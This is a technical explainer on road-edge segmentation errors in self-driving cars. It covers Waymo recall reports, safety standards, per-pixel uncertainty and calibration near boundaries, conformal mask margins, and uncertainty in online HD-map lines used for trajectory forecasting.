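In the United States, manufacturers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Three of Waymo's reports concern poles, barriers and closed lanes, which all limit where a car may drive:

| Recall | Vehicles | Perception | Map | Planning or response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, utility pole | 672 | Low "damage score" for the pole | No hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface | Intended path led through the pole |
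| 2025, chains and gates | 1,212 | How the system detected the barrier | Not mentioned | How it responded to the detection |
| 2026, motorway construction zones | 3,871 | Did not recognise the zone | Not named as a defect | Gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards |

The reports on the chains and gates and on the construction zones list failures of perception, response, or both as possible. None of the three reports mentions segmentation or gives the cause of the defect.

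The pole crash comes closest to an edge error. On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix. According to Traffic Technology Today, the pole stood flush with the road surface, and the alley had no kerb or clear road edge. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to occur together for such a crash: the map condition, the low damage score, a path through the pole, and no other nearby objects that the car would have avoided. Waymo changed how the software responds to poles and added hard road edges around them to the map.

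The 2024 blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* disputes that the map was wrong, arguing that the whole surface of the alley was drivable and that the new map edges are only a workaround. On this reading, a perfect road segmentation would not have prevented the crash, since the missing information was that the car must avoid the pole.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. Segmentation networks often miss thin objects such as chains, but Waymo does not say in the report whether detection or the car's response was at fault in any single collision.

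A network could also label every pixel of a closed lane correctly as road, since the surface is still asphalt, and not show that the lane is closed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), seven cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, 2026, by driving between the cones that closed them. Waymo's changes included better recognition of construction zones, lower speeds near them and a higher priority for avoiding them.

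In November 2026, Waymo issued two more recalls, one over closed motorway lanes and one over manual traffic control, days after California had barred its cars from motorways (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488 and describes the second fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

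An older crash seems more like a segmentation failure, though investigators' findings do not establish that a network gave the trailer involved the wrong class. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S using the Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a white trailer crossing a road in Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer's white side against the bright sky. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention and overreliance on automation. It also found that the car's system was not designed to identify a truck crossing its path. NHTSA closed its investigation without identifying a defect.

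Recall files are a poor guide to how often edge errors occur. A car that scrapes a kerb may never appear in one, and a short defect description may not identify the network that made the error.

### What standards and regulations require

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when no component has broken, such as when a sensor or algorithm cannot handle a situation. Developers who follow it identify the conditions that can trigger such hazards, test for them and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including its training data and the evidence that it meets its safety requirements. Neither sets a minimum pixel accuracy or IoU for road segmentation. A developer could cite such a score as evidence but would still need to connect it to a hazard.

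UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, sets requirements for distance and vehicle behaviour. For a system that drives at up to 60 km/h, the manufacturer must declare a forward detection range of at least 46 metres. The system must also detect across the full width of the neighbouring lanes and keep the outer edge of the front tyre from crossing the outer edge of the lane marking. A system whose segmentation network has a high IoU would still fail that last requirement if the network's few misplaced pixels led the tyre over the line.

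## Why segmentation uncertainty is high at every boundary

A vehicle could allow for a badly placed edge if its network also estimated how reliable each label is. Many networks can produce an uncertainty map, an image in which brighter pixels have less certain labels. On road scenes, these maps nearly always show bright lines along kerbs, poles and the outlines of cars, even where the labels are correct. When a network mislabels a pedestrian as road, the map can show as little uncertainty there as on the surrounding asphalt.

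### Computing an uncertainty for each pixel

The cheapest measures use the softmax values that the network produces anyway. One is 1 minus the top value. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, use two others, the margin D and the entropy E:

D = 1 − p₁ + p₂

E = −(1/ln q) × Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two largest softmax values and q is the number of classes. Both measures are 0 if one class has all the probability and 1 if all classes are equally likely.

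With the three classes road, pavement and pedestrian, a pixel in the middle of the road might have values of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The terms −p ln p are 0.020, 0.046 and 0.046. They add up to 0.112, and dividing by ln 3 (1.099) gives an entropy of 0.10. The pixel beside the kerb in the first section had values of 0.49, 0.45 and 0.06. Its terms are 0.350, 0.359 and 0.169, which give an entropy of 0.80.

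| Measure | Middle of the road | Beside the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minus the top softmax value | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Margin | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Entropy | 0.10 | 0.80 |

None of these measures separates aleatoric uncertainty, such as that from an ambiguous edge, from epistemic uncertainty, such as that from an unfamiliar object. Repeated predictions can help. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network several times with a different random set of units switched off, while an ensemble runs several separately trained networks. Both methods average the softmax values and measure how much the predictions disagree.

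Suppose two networks both give a pixel a probability of 0.5 for road and 0.5 for pavement. For another pixel, one network gives 0.9 for road and 0.1 for pavement, and the other gives the reverse. The average prediction is the same for both pixels, but the networks disagree only about the second. Subtracting the average entropy of the networks' predictions from the entropy of their average prediction measures this disagreement, giving 0 bits for the first pixel and 0.53 bits for the second.

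Logit sampling targets aleatoric uncertainty. The network predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each class's raw score, and the software draws many sets of scores from these distributions. Shojaei Miandashti and colleagues replaced the draws with a formula for the confidence in the leading class, class 1:

confidence ≈ Πᵢ Φ((μ₁ − μᵢ) / √(σ₁² + σᵢ²))

The product runs over all other classes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the paper's example, the leading class has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Its two rivals have means of 1 and −1 and standard deviations of 1 and 4. The leading class beats the first rival with a probability of 0.983 but the second with only 0.887, because the second rival's scores vary more widely. The product is 0.872, just below the exact probability of 0.874 that the leading class beats both. The formula is conservative because the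 product can never exceed the exact value.

The team measured run times and calibration for a LiDAR network called RangeViT. The calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with each range of confidence counting equally:

| Method | Run time, relative to one plain pass | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax value | 1 | 5.8% |
| Dropout | 6 | 4.7% |
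| Ensemble | 5 | 4.6% |
| Logit sampling, 50 draws | 40 | 2.1% |
| Sampling-free formula | 3 | 2.1% |
| Sampling-free formula with an ensemble | 15 | 1.7% |

*Lightweight Uncertainty Quantification with Simplex Semantic Segmentation for Terrain Traversability* (Dijk, Burghouts and colleagues, 2024) presents an add-on for off-road robots that needs even less computation. It gives each class a fixed reference point, with the points as far apart as possible, and measures how far a pixel's features lie from the nearest one. It runs in a single pass and adds 1,285 weights to a network of 11.9 million, or about 0.01%.

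### Bright lines along correct edges

A network's scores change gradually across an edge. In the earlier example of a coarse grid, the road score's lead over the pavement score shrank by 0.5 per pixel and reached zero after 6 pixels. Both classes have a softmax value of 0.5 at that point, and the higher value is only 0.73 two pixels to either side. The scores pass through or close to a tie wherever one label changes to another, so the uncertainty map is bright there.

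Suppose the network draws the same kerb 5 pixels too far out. The whole pattern of scores moves with it, so the bright line looks the same as before but lies 5 pixels from the true kerb. At the true kerb, the road score leads by 2.5, which gives road a softmax value of 0.92. The misclassified pixels nearest the true kerb therefore look fairly certain. The bright line marks where the network has put the boundary, whether or not that is correct.

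High uncertainty at an edge is often the correct output. If 60% of annotators would label a pixel on a grassy verge as road, the training loss is lowest when the softmax value for road is 0.6. Errors are also more common near edges, so an uncertainty map can resemble an error map. But most pixels near a boundary are still labelled correctly, as the *Semantic Prism* figures showed.

LiDAR maps show the same pattern. Shojaei Miandashti and colleagues found high uncertainty where pavement meets street, around tree trunks, in distant areas with few points, and on the ground beneath vehicles. Even people labelling by hand often cannot tell whether a point under a vehicle belongs to the vehicle or the ground. *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR Scene Semantic Segmentation* (2024) found that aleatoric uncertainty was highest along class boundaries, on distant objects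 and in partly hidden areas.

Measuring only epistemic uncertainty still produces high values at boundaries. *Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* (2026) found that it was higher at boundaries between regions, on pedestrians and on thin poles, and much lower on roads and buildings. On one LiDAR dataset, the method flagged more than nine in ten of the patches that a network had labelled inaccurately. However, the published figures imply that patches flagged despite accurate labels made up more than 40% of all patches, which is too much of the scene for a car to slow down for.

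### Why a missed object can stay dark

Softmax divides the probability among the listed classes, with no option for "none of these". If a network assigns a pedestrian's pixels 0.98 for road and 0.01 for each of the other two classes, their entropy is 0.10, the same as for correctly labelled asphalt with the same probabilities. The uncertainty map may not even show a bright outline around the pedestrian, because the predicted labels contain no boundary there.

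Ding, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Local Temperature Scaling for Probability Calibration*, point out that the loss can keep falling after every training pixel has the right label, so training continues to push each pixel's highest softmax value towards 1. Shojaei Miandashti and colleagues show a LiDAR scan in which three misclassified objects had low uncertainty under plain softmax but higher uncertainty under their own method.

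Dijk and colleagues tested whether uncertainty could separate images of fog and fire from images like those in the training set. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, plain softmax scored 0.478 and their add-on scored 0.881. The test was coarse, since it treated every pixel of the fog and fire images as unfamiliar. On ordinary street scenes from KITTI, the two methods scored almost the same, with 0.853 for softmax and 0.859 for the add-on.

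Methods that need more computation do not reliably find missed objects either. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, list benchmark results for unknown obstacles on the road. On Lost and Found, the F1 score over obstacles was 10.3% for the top softmax value, 13.0% for dropout and 2.7% for an ensemble. On another set of obstacle images, the scores were 6.3%, 1.1% and 1.3%. Differences between the underlying networks may explain part of these gaps. Networks trained on similar images can also assign the same wrong label, and then neither dropout nor an ensemble reveals the error.

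### False alarms in detectors of unknown objects

Many detectors of unknown objects flag pixels with low confidence. Pixels along a correctly labelled kerb have low confidence too, so they can set off a false alarm.

In *Standardized Max Logits*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021) reduced these false alarms without retraining the network. They use each pixel's highest raw score, before softmax. The typical size of this score differs between classes, so they subtract the predicted class's average and divide by its standard deviation. Working inwards from up to 8 pixels away, they then replace the scores near predicted boundaries with the average of nearby scores from outside the boundary band. Finally, they smooth the whole map.

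They tested this on 100 images of obstacles on roads. The false-alarm rate below is the share of normal pixels that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels. Average precision measures how well the score ranks obstacle pixels above normal ones.

| Score | False-alarm rate | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax value | 45.6% | 6.0% |
| Highest raw score | 38.1% | 18.8% |
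| Standardised by class | 15.5% | 27.6% |
| With boundary scores replaced | 14.6% | 31.6% |
| With smoothing as well | 14.5% | 36.6% |

Standardising by class lowered the false-alarm rate far more than treating the boundaries did, so boundaries are only part of the problem, at least by this measure. Smoothing slightly raised the false-alarm rate when the boundary scores were not replaced first, probably because high uncertainty at the edges spread into neighbouring regions.

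False alarms also remove correct labels from ordinary pixels. Jung and colleagues applied the same 95% threshold to Cityscapes and counted every flagged pixel as unknown. The mIoU fell from 80.3% to 19.2% when they flagged pixels by the top softmax value, but only to 68.7% with their own method. Their method's extra steps increased the processing time per image from 61 to 75 milliseconds. They warn that smoothing can erase obstacles as small as the noise.

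Varghese and colleagues use SAM 2, a large general-purpose segmentation model, to find the road, and treat areas of low road confidence as possible obstacles. SAM 2 tends to stop a few pixels short of kerbs, pavement edges and guardrails, which leaves thin strips that look like obstacles, so the team widens the road mask by 10 pixels. They also remove the car's own bonnet and any patch smaller than 200 pixels. They then compare each remaining patch's estimated depth with that of the surrounding road to rule out flat features such as manhole covers and painted arrows.

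On a set of street videos with obstacles, the method had a pixel average precision of 93.3% before any of this filtering. After widening the road mask, the F1 score over whole obstacles was still only 2.9%, because small fragments and the bonnet counted as false obstacles. Removing the small fragments raised it to 23.0%, and the depth check to 33.7%. On Lost and Found, where obstacles are mostly well away from the road edge, the F1 score was already 48.9% after widening the mask and rose only to 49.6% after the last step.

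The size limit can also remove real obstacles. With the Cityscapes camera described earlier, a box 30 centimetres wide and tall covers fewer than 200 pixels when it is more than about 48 metres away.

Another approach is to find candidate objects first, then pick out their pixels. *OoDDINO* (2025) added this step to an existing detector and cut its false-alarm rate from 11.7% to 7.8% on images with unknown objects anywhere in the scene, and from 0.6% to 0.06% on images with obstacles on the road. These figures cover all false alarms, not just those at boundaries.

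### Judging whole segments

Rottmann and colleagues assess whole segments instead of flagging individual pixels. A segment is a connected region to which the network has given one class. A pixel in a segment belongs to its interior if all eight neighbouring pixels are also in the segment, and otherwise to its boundary. The method averages the entropy and the margin separately over the interior and the boundary.

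Averaging entropy over a whole segment would make small objects look more uncertain, because a larger share of their pixels lie on the boundary. Suppose every boundary pixel has an entropy of 0.8 and every interior pixel has 0.1. A segment of 50 by 50 pixels then has an average entropy of 0.15, while one of 5 by 5 pixels has 0.55, even though both may be correct.

In meta-classification, a second, much simpler model uses 15 such measures, including the segment's size, along with its average class probabilities, to predict whether the segment is false. A false segment is a whole-region error, meaning that it does not overlap any true region of its predicted class.

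The method was tested on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, in which a strong network had predicted 45,194 segments, 11,331 of them false. Entropy correlated with a segment's IoU at −0.72 in the interior and −0.44 at the boundary. For the margin, the correlations were −0.85 in the interior and −0.60 at the boundary. Uncertainty inside a segment is therefore a much better sign of a bad segment than uncertainty along its boundary.

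The second model correctly judged whether a segment was false for 81.9% of the segments. Using average entropy alone would have been right for 76.3%, and calling every segment correct for 74.9%. The model caught 6,851 false segments and missed 4,480, or 40% of all false segments. Its accuracy implies that it also rejected about 3,700 correct segments. A developer can lower the threshold to catch more false segments, but the model will then reject more correct ones. The test left out segments without any interior, such as a distant pole two pixels wide.

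Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues extended the method to video in *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* by adding the same measures from up to ten previous frames. On KITTI scenes, the chance that the second model ranked a correct segment above a false one rose by about 5 percentage points, to 88.7%. Much of that gain probably came from using a more powerful second model, since the more powerful model benefited little from the extra frames. *False Positive Detection and Prediction Quality Estimation for LiDAR Point Cloud Segmentation* (2021) applies the same split between interior and boundary to laser scans.

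Meta-classification can only reject segments that the network has predicted. If the network labels a pedestrian as road, there is no pedestrian segment to assess, and the road segment is accepted because most of it is road. *MetaFusion* (2019) addresses this gap by first labelling the image with a rule that favours rare classes, much like the cost-based rule described earlier. A second model then filters the extra segments.

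### Calibration near the edge

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, sorts pixels into bins by confidence. It then averages the gap between each bin's mean confidence and its share of correct labels, weighting each bin by its number of pixels. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* that well-filled bins can dominate the result. In a road scene, most of the pixels in those bins lie inside roads, buildings and sky. If 88% of the pixels have a gap of 1 point and the 12% near boundaries have a gap of 20, the overall error is only about 3.3 points.

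Opposite errors in the same bin can also cancel out. Suppose all pixels in a bin have 90% confidence. If 80% of them are interior pixels with 95% accuracy and 20% are edge pixels with 70% accuracy, the bin's overall accuracy is 90% and its calibration looks perfect.

Ding and colleagues measured the difference on CamVid, a dataset of street scenes, using 233 test images:

| Method | Error over all pixels | Error within 2 pixels of a boundary |
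|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 7.8% | 22.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 3.5% | 12.7% |
| Local temperature scaling | 3.4% | 11.8% |
| Training with focal loss | 3.5% | 8.7% |
| Focal loss and local scaling | 3.1% | 11.1% |

Temperature scaling divides all raw scores by one number, which engineers choose using separate labelled images. Dividing by 2 would lower the confidence for the road pixel above from 0.98 to 0.83. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the labels don't change. Ding and colleagues' local version predicts a separate divisor for each pixel. Focal loss, a training loss that gives less weight to pixels the network already labels correctly with high confidence, produced the best result near boundaries. Adding local scaling reduced the overall error but increased the error at boundaries, which an average over all pixels would have hidden.

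Zeevi, Lieffrig and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty*, propose a boundary-aware calibration error. It groups pixels into bands by their distance from the true boundary and adds up the gaps:

BA-ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ × |average uncertainty in band i − error rate in band i|

The weight wᵢ is larger for bands closer to the boundary. Zeevi and colleagues tested the score on 36 prostate scans, each with two uncertainty maps, one diffuse and one with uncertainty concentrated near boundaries. The concentrated map did better in 89.6% of comparisons using the new score and in 83.3% using the ordinary calibration error. They assumed that the concentrated map was better, so the test mainly shows that the score is better for the pattern its designers wanted.

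Kirscher and colleagues have since used the boundary-aware score to compare ways of calibrating an ensemble of five networks on Cityscapes, brain scans and aerial images of roads. They warn that some calibration methods change which class has the highest value. Near-ties between classes are most common along edges, so these methods can shift the outlines of regions, as happened with brain tumours in one of their examples. They designed versions that calibrate well and cannot change the labels.

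Even a perfect boundary-aware score would not show whether a particular kerb is in the right place. Suppose 25% of the labels in a band along the boundaries are wrong, and a network gives every pixel in that band an uncertainty of 0.25. The gap between uncertainty and error rate is zero, but the uncertainty is the same for correct and misplaced kerbs.

Good calibration for single pixels also does not ensure good calibration for whole areas. If 1,000 pixels each have a 99% chance of being free road and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole area is free is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Real errors occur in clusters, so the true chance is far higher. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) found that segmentation networks were consistently underconfident about empty areas on Cityscapes when pixels were treated as independent. Even after temperature scaling, their calibration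 error was at least ten times that of the paper's own model, which predicts empty areas directly.

### Widening a mask until it covers the truth

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin with a stated success rate. Mossina and Friedrich (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets*, apply it to masks, using only the finished masks and no softmax values. The method has four steps:

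1. Choose an accepted failure rate α, such as 10%, and the share τ of the true object that the widened mask must cover, such as 99%.
2. Collect n labelled images that played no part in training.
3. For each image, widen the predicted mask pixel by pixel until it covers the share τ, and record the number of pixels needed.
4. Sort these numbers from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

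With 99 images and α = 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest number. Widening every new mask by this margin makes it cover the required share of the object with a probability of at least 90%. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 1% requires at least 99 images, and 0.1% requires at least 999.

On images of bowel polyps, masks had to be widened by an average of 17.5 pixels to cover 99% of the polyp in 90% of images, which made them 1.8 times as large. Doing the same in 95% of images took 58.6 pixels and made the masks 4.1 times as large. A few badly segmented images can therefore mean a wide margin for all the others. If the network misses a separate part of an object, only a very wide margin will reach it. A margin can't help if the network misses the whole object, because there is no mask to widen.

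*Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) offers several alternative masks instead of one widened mask. Several masks are more useful when the network may have wrongly joined or split regions. The paper also points out that a widened mask gives no guarantee about IoU, since it can cover the true mask and many extra pixels.

For driving, a developer would widen the non-road mask, since widening the road mask would mark some of the pavement beside the road as drivable. A fixed margin in pixels would cover far more ground at long range than close to the car.

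The guarantee requires the images used to set the margin to come from the same mix of scenes as the images the car records. A margin set on dry summer roads has no guaranteed success rate in snow. The guarantee also holds only on average over all images, so a 90% success rate could mean nearly 100% on clearly marked streets and 50% on country lanes with ragged verges. In video, failures would also occur in consecutive frames, because those frames show the same verge in the same light.

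## Predicting a road edge together with its error margin

An online map can store a separate error margin, in metres, for each point of the road edge, so the margin can be narrow beside the car and wide behind a parked van. Conformal prediction instead widens every mask by the same number of pixels.

### From a labelled area to a line of points

To get a road edge from a labelled bird's-eye view, software has to find the cells along the rim of the road, put them in order and close the gaps. Online mapping networks such as MapTR skip these steps by outputting the edge directly as a chain of points.

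Monninger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *MapDiffusion* that most planning systems need lines, because each line is a separate object with a consistent shape.

Lines also make uncertainty easier to use. If a grid cell beside the kerb has a probability of 0.6 of being road, a planner cannot work out from that number alone how far away to stay. The true edge could be 5 or 50 centimetres away, depending on how quickly the probability falls in the neighbouring cells. If the map instead places the edge 1.2 metres from the car's side, with a typical error of 10 centimetres, the planner can subtract a margin directly from the free space. However, a grid has the advantage of being able to represent uncertainty of any shape, such as two possible kerbs with nothing between them.

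### A centre and a scale for every point

Gu and colleagues added position uncertainty to existing mapping networks by changing little more than the output layers and the training loss. For each coordinate of each point, the network predicts a centre μ and a scale b, which together define a Laplace distribution:

p(v) = 1/(2b) × exp(−|v − μ| / b)

The probability is highest at the centre and falls off exponentially on both sides. The chance that the true coordinate v is more than x away from the centre is exp(−x/b). With b = 10 centimetres, the chance of an error above 30 centimetres is 5%, split equally between the two sides.

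Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability density, summed over the points i of a line and their two coordinates j:

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ [ln(2bᵢⱼ) + |vᵢⱼ − μᵢⱼ| / bᵢⱼ]

The first term grows with the scale, so it penalises vagueness. The second divides the error by the scale, so it penalises overconfidence. Take one coordinate of a kerb point that is really 3.0 metres to the side but that the network places at 3.2 metres:

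| Scale b | ln(2b) | Error divided by b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm (overconfident) | −2.30 | 4.00 | 1.70 |
| 20 cm | −0.92 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 1 m (vague) | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.89 |

The loss is lowest when the scale equals the error. The error on a new image is unknown when the network predicts the scale, so the scale that gives the lowest loss over many similar points is their average error. Small scales reduce the loss where the network is accurate. If the kerb point were only 2 centimetres off, a scale of 5 centimetres would bring the loss down to −1.90.

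Gu and colleagues also tried the more common Gaussian distribution, but training was less stable and the maps were less accurate. A Gaussian penalises large errors much more heavily than a Laplace distribution does. An error of five times the scale parameter adds 5 to the Laplace loss, while an error of five standard deviations adds 12.5 to the Gaussian loss.

Adding the scales hardly changed the map scores of three of the four networks tested. The score of the fourth, StreamMapNet, which keeps information from earlier frames, fell from 77.9% to 70.4%.

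### Where the margins grow

The predicted scales were larger where a parked car or a roadside object hid part of the road from the cameras. They also generally grew with distance, as expected from the geometry of a single camera. StreamMapNet's scales, however, stayed fairly constant with distance and were smaller behind obstacles, probably because earlier frames had shown the hidden stretch.

In a crowded car park, all the networks had trouble separating the roadway from the parking bays. At night, uncertainty increased for pedestrian crossings but not for road edges or lane dividers. Speed made no clear difference, but the dataset, nuScenes, contains little fast driving.

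### What forecasts gain from the margins

Gu and colleagues then passed the maps to two networks, HiVT and DenseTNT, that forecast how road users will move over the next three seconds. The networks received either the points alone or the points with their scales and class probabilities. They output six candidate paths for each road user, and the scores count only the best one. The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the best path ends more than 2 metres from the true position.

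Uncertainty improved forecasts by up to 15%, measured as a relative reduction in the miss rate. With MapTR's maps, for example, HiVT's miss rate fell from 9.8% to 8.3%, while its mean position error fell by only 4%, from 40.2 to 38.5 centimetres. Training also became up to 50% faster. With MapTR's maps, DenseTNT needed four passes through the training data instead of eight, and the reductions with the other maps were 22–43%.

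The gains were not universal. With maps from MapTRv2, a successor to MapTR, DenseTNT's mean error rose by 4% when it received the uncertainty.

A better map score did not ensure better forecasts. MapTRv2 scored 55.4% and MapTR 44.9%, yet HiVT's forecasts were slightly worse with MapTRv2's maps. DenseTNT's forecasts were better with predicted lane centrelines than with the true ones. The mapping network sometimes drew several centrelines in one lane, and these erroneous duplicates gave DenseTNT more endpoints to choose from.

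### When the margins do not help

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, examined when map uncertainty helps trajectory prediction. They compared how far the car turned over the past two seconds and over the next two. In 52% of cases the two were nearly the same, because the car was driving straight or following a steady curve. Here the mean error was 0.3490 metres with the uncertainty estimates of Gu and colleagues and 0.3466 metres without them.

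The difference is 2.4 millimetres, far too small to matter on the road, but it suggests that map uncertainty adds nothing when a car's past movement already predicts its path. The uncertainty helped when the movement changed, for example when a car left a straight road for a bend.

Zhang and colleagues therefore make two forecasts, one with the uncertainty and one without. A small network compares the two predicted paths and gives them weights that add up to 1. The forecast without uncertainty received an average weight of 0.82 in steady motion and 0.37 otherwise. Choosing the weights from camera images instead gave worse forecasts, usually worse than using no uncertainty at all.

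They also changed the shape of the margin. Two separate Laplace distributions treat a point's forward and sideways errors as independent. Zhang and colleagues use a two-dimensional Gaussian with the covariance matrix

Σ = [σ₁², ρσ₁σ₂; ρσ₁σ₂, σ₂²]

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations in the two directions, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The correlation matters for edges that run diagonally. Suppose a kerb runs at 45 degrees to the car, and the network predicts a point's position with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres across the kerb and 1 metre along it. The error along the kerb is harmless, since sliding a point along a line does not move the line. Both coordinates have a standard deviation of 71 centimetres. Without the correlation, the margin across the kerb would also be 71 centimetres, seven times too wide. With ρ = 0.98, it is 10 centimetres.

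Modelling covariance alone lowered HiVT's mean error by 0.3–3.5% compared with treating errors as independent. Together with the weighting, the method improved forecasts by up to 23.6%, which is again a relative cut in the miss rate, from 20.8% to 15.9%, for DenseTNT with maps that include centrelines. The 20.8% came from using the earlier uncertainty method, which had raised the miss rate from 17.2% with no uncertainty. Compared with that plain map, the new method cut the miss rate by about 7.5%.

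### Errors that neighbouring points share

A slight camera tilt shifts all the points of a kerb together. Both methods described so far treat the errors at different points as independent, which distorts the error margin for the whole line.

Errors along a line average out in the same way as errors in successive frames. For a kerb of 20 points, each with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the average position has a standard deviation of 4.5 centimetres if the errors are independent, but still 20 centimetres if all the points share the same error. A planner that treats shared errors as independent would underestimate the uncertainty in the kerb's average position. It could also overestimate the chance that at least one point lies outside its margin. If each point has a 95% chance of lying within its margin, the chance that all 20 do is 36% with independent errors but 95% with a shared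 error.

Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Matters*, model the errors of a whole line together. A line of 50 points has 100 coordinates, so a full covariance matrix has 10,000 entries, and networks trained to predict it directly were unstable. They split the matrix into two parts:

Σ = D + κLLᵀ

D holds the independent error of each coordinate. L has only 24 columns, each describing a way in which the whole line can vary, such as a sideways shift or a change in curvature. Together, D and L take a quarter as many numbers as the full matrix. The factor κ starts at zero and increases gradually, so the network learns the independent errors first. Lines drawn from the resulting distribution are smooth, whereas those from the independent model zigzag.

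Here are HiVT's forecasts with the best of the maps they tested, which include centrelines:

| Map | Mean error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, no uncertainty | 37.9 cm | 8.5% |
| Predicted, independent errors | 36.6 cm | 7.6% |
| Predicted, shared errors | 34.2 cm | 5.6% |
| True map | 33.6 cm | 5.4% |

Modeling the errors as shared brought the forecasts close to those made with a true map. Part of the gain comes from the new way the method feeds in the network's confidence in each line, not from the covariance. In a separate test with MapTR's maps, that change alone accounted for about a third of the improvement in mean error over modeling the errors as independent.

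### Two possible edges, or the wrong kind of line

A margin around one line works poorly when the edge could be in two very different places. Suppose a delivery van hides the kerb, which either continues 3 metres to the side or turns into an entrance and reappears at 8 metres. If both are equally likely, every predicted centre from 3 to 8 metres has the same average error of 2.5 metres, so the Laplace loss does not favour the two real possibilities over a kerb in the middle of the entrance.

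Monninger and colleagues estimate uncertainty by generating ten complete maps and comparing them. For each map, their network starts from different random lines and refines them step by step to fit the camera images. The uncertainty is high where the maps differ, and it was 31% higher in areas hidden from the cameras. But the values are only relative, so a planner cannot use them as an error margin in metres.

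A line can also be in the right place but have the wrong class. A car may cross a lane divider when the way is clear but should not cross a kerb, so confusing the two is dangerous even if the position is exact. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty in both class and position, using two output branches that take features from different depths of the same network. Class uncertainty is the squared difference between the branches' class probabilities, and position uncertainty measures how far apart their predicted positions are.

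When HiVT used MapTR's maps, its miss rate was 8.3% with position uncertainty alone, 8.1% with class uncertainty alone and 7.5% with both. Position uncertainty alone raised DenseTNT's miss rate from 35.4% to 42.9%, but adding class uncertainty lowered it to 34.3%. The largest gain over the method of Gu and colleagues was a 22% cut in HiVT's miss rate. The miss rate rose in two of the eight combinations of mapping and forecasting networks.

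### What counts as a correct line

The usual score for online maps is mean average precision. Each predicted line is matched to a true line of the same class using the Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from every point on one line to the nearest point on the other, does the same in the opposite direction and combines the two averages. A prediction counts as correct if this distance is below a threshold. The final score is an average over the classes and over thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres.

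These thresholds are wide for a car. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 75 centimetres of clearance on each side. An edge drawn half a metre too far out would use up two thirds of that, yet Bencheikh Lehocine, Lilja and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chamfer Distance*, point out that such a line can still get a perfect score. The two wider thresholds accept errors larger than the whole clearance. (Gu and colleagues write the Chamfer distance as the sum of the two averages, not their mean. By that formula, the thresholds allow offsets of only 25, 50 and 75 centimetres.)

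Averaging along the line also hides local errors. If a network traces 36 metres of a 40-metre kerb exactly but draws the other 4 metres up to 2 metres out of place, the average distance is at most about 20 centimetres. The line counts as correct at every threshold, even if the misplaced stretch is where the car will pull in.

Bencheikh Lehocine and colleagues propose a distance that compares the points in order and keeps the size of the error. In its simplest form it is

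d = min [Σ (distances between matched points) + (c/2) × (number of unmatched points)]

The minimum is over all ways of matching points without changing their order. The cutoff c is the largest error at which two points can still usefully match, for example 1.5 metres. The paper scales the result to between 0 and 1. For two lines with 20 points each, this gives 0.125 if every matched pair of points is 10 centimetres apart and 0.5 if every pair is 50 centimetres apart. The usual score can treat both cases as perfect.

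The score for a complete map combines this distance with the network's confidence in each line. On nuScenes, the new score ranked three leading networks in the same order as the old one. Missed and false lines hurt all three networks' scores more than misplaced lines did. Placing edges more precisely would therefore not solve most of the problem, at least by this measure.

Another proposal, from *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026), divides the car's surroundings into rings by distance and reports the error in each ring as a Chamfer distance in metres. This measure ignores missed lines and duplicates, so it complements the usual score but does not replace it.

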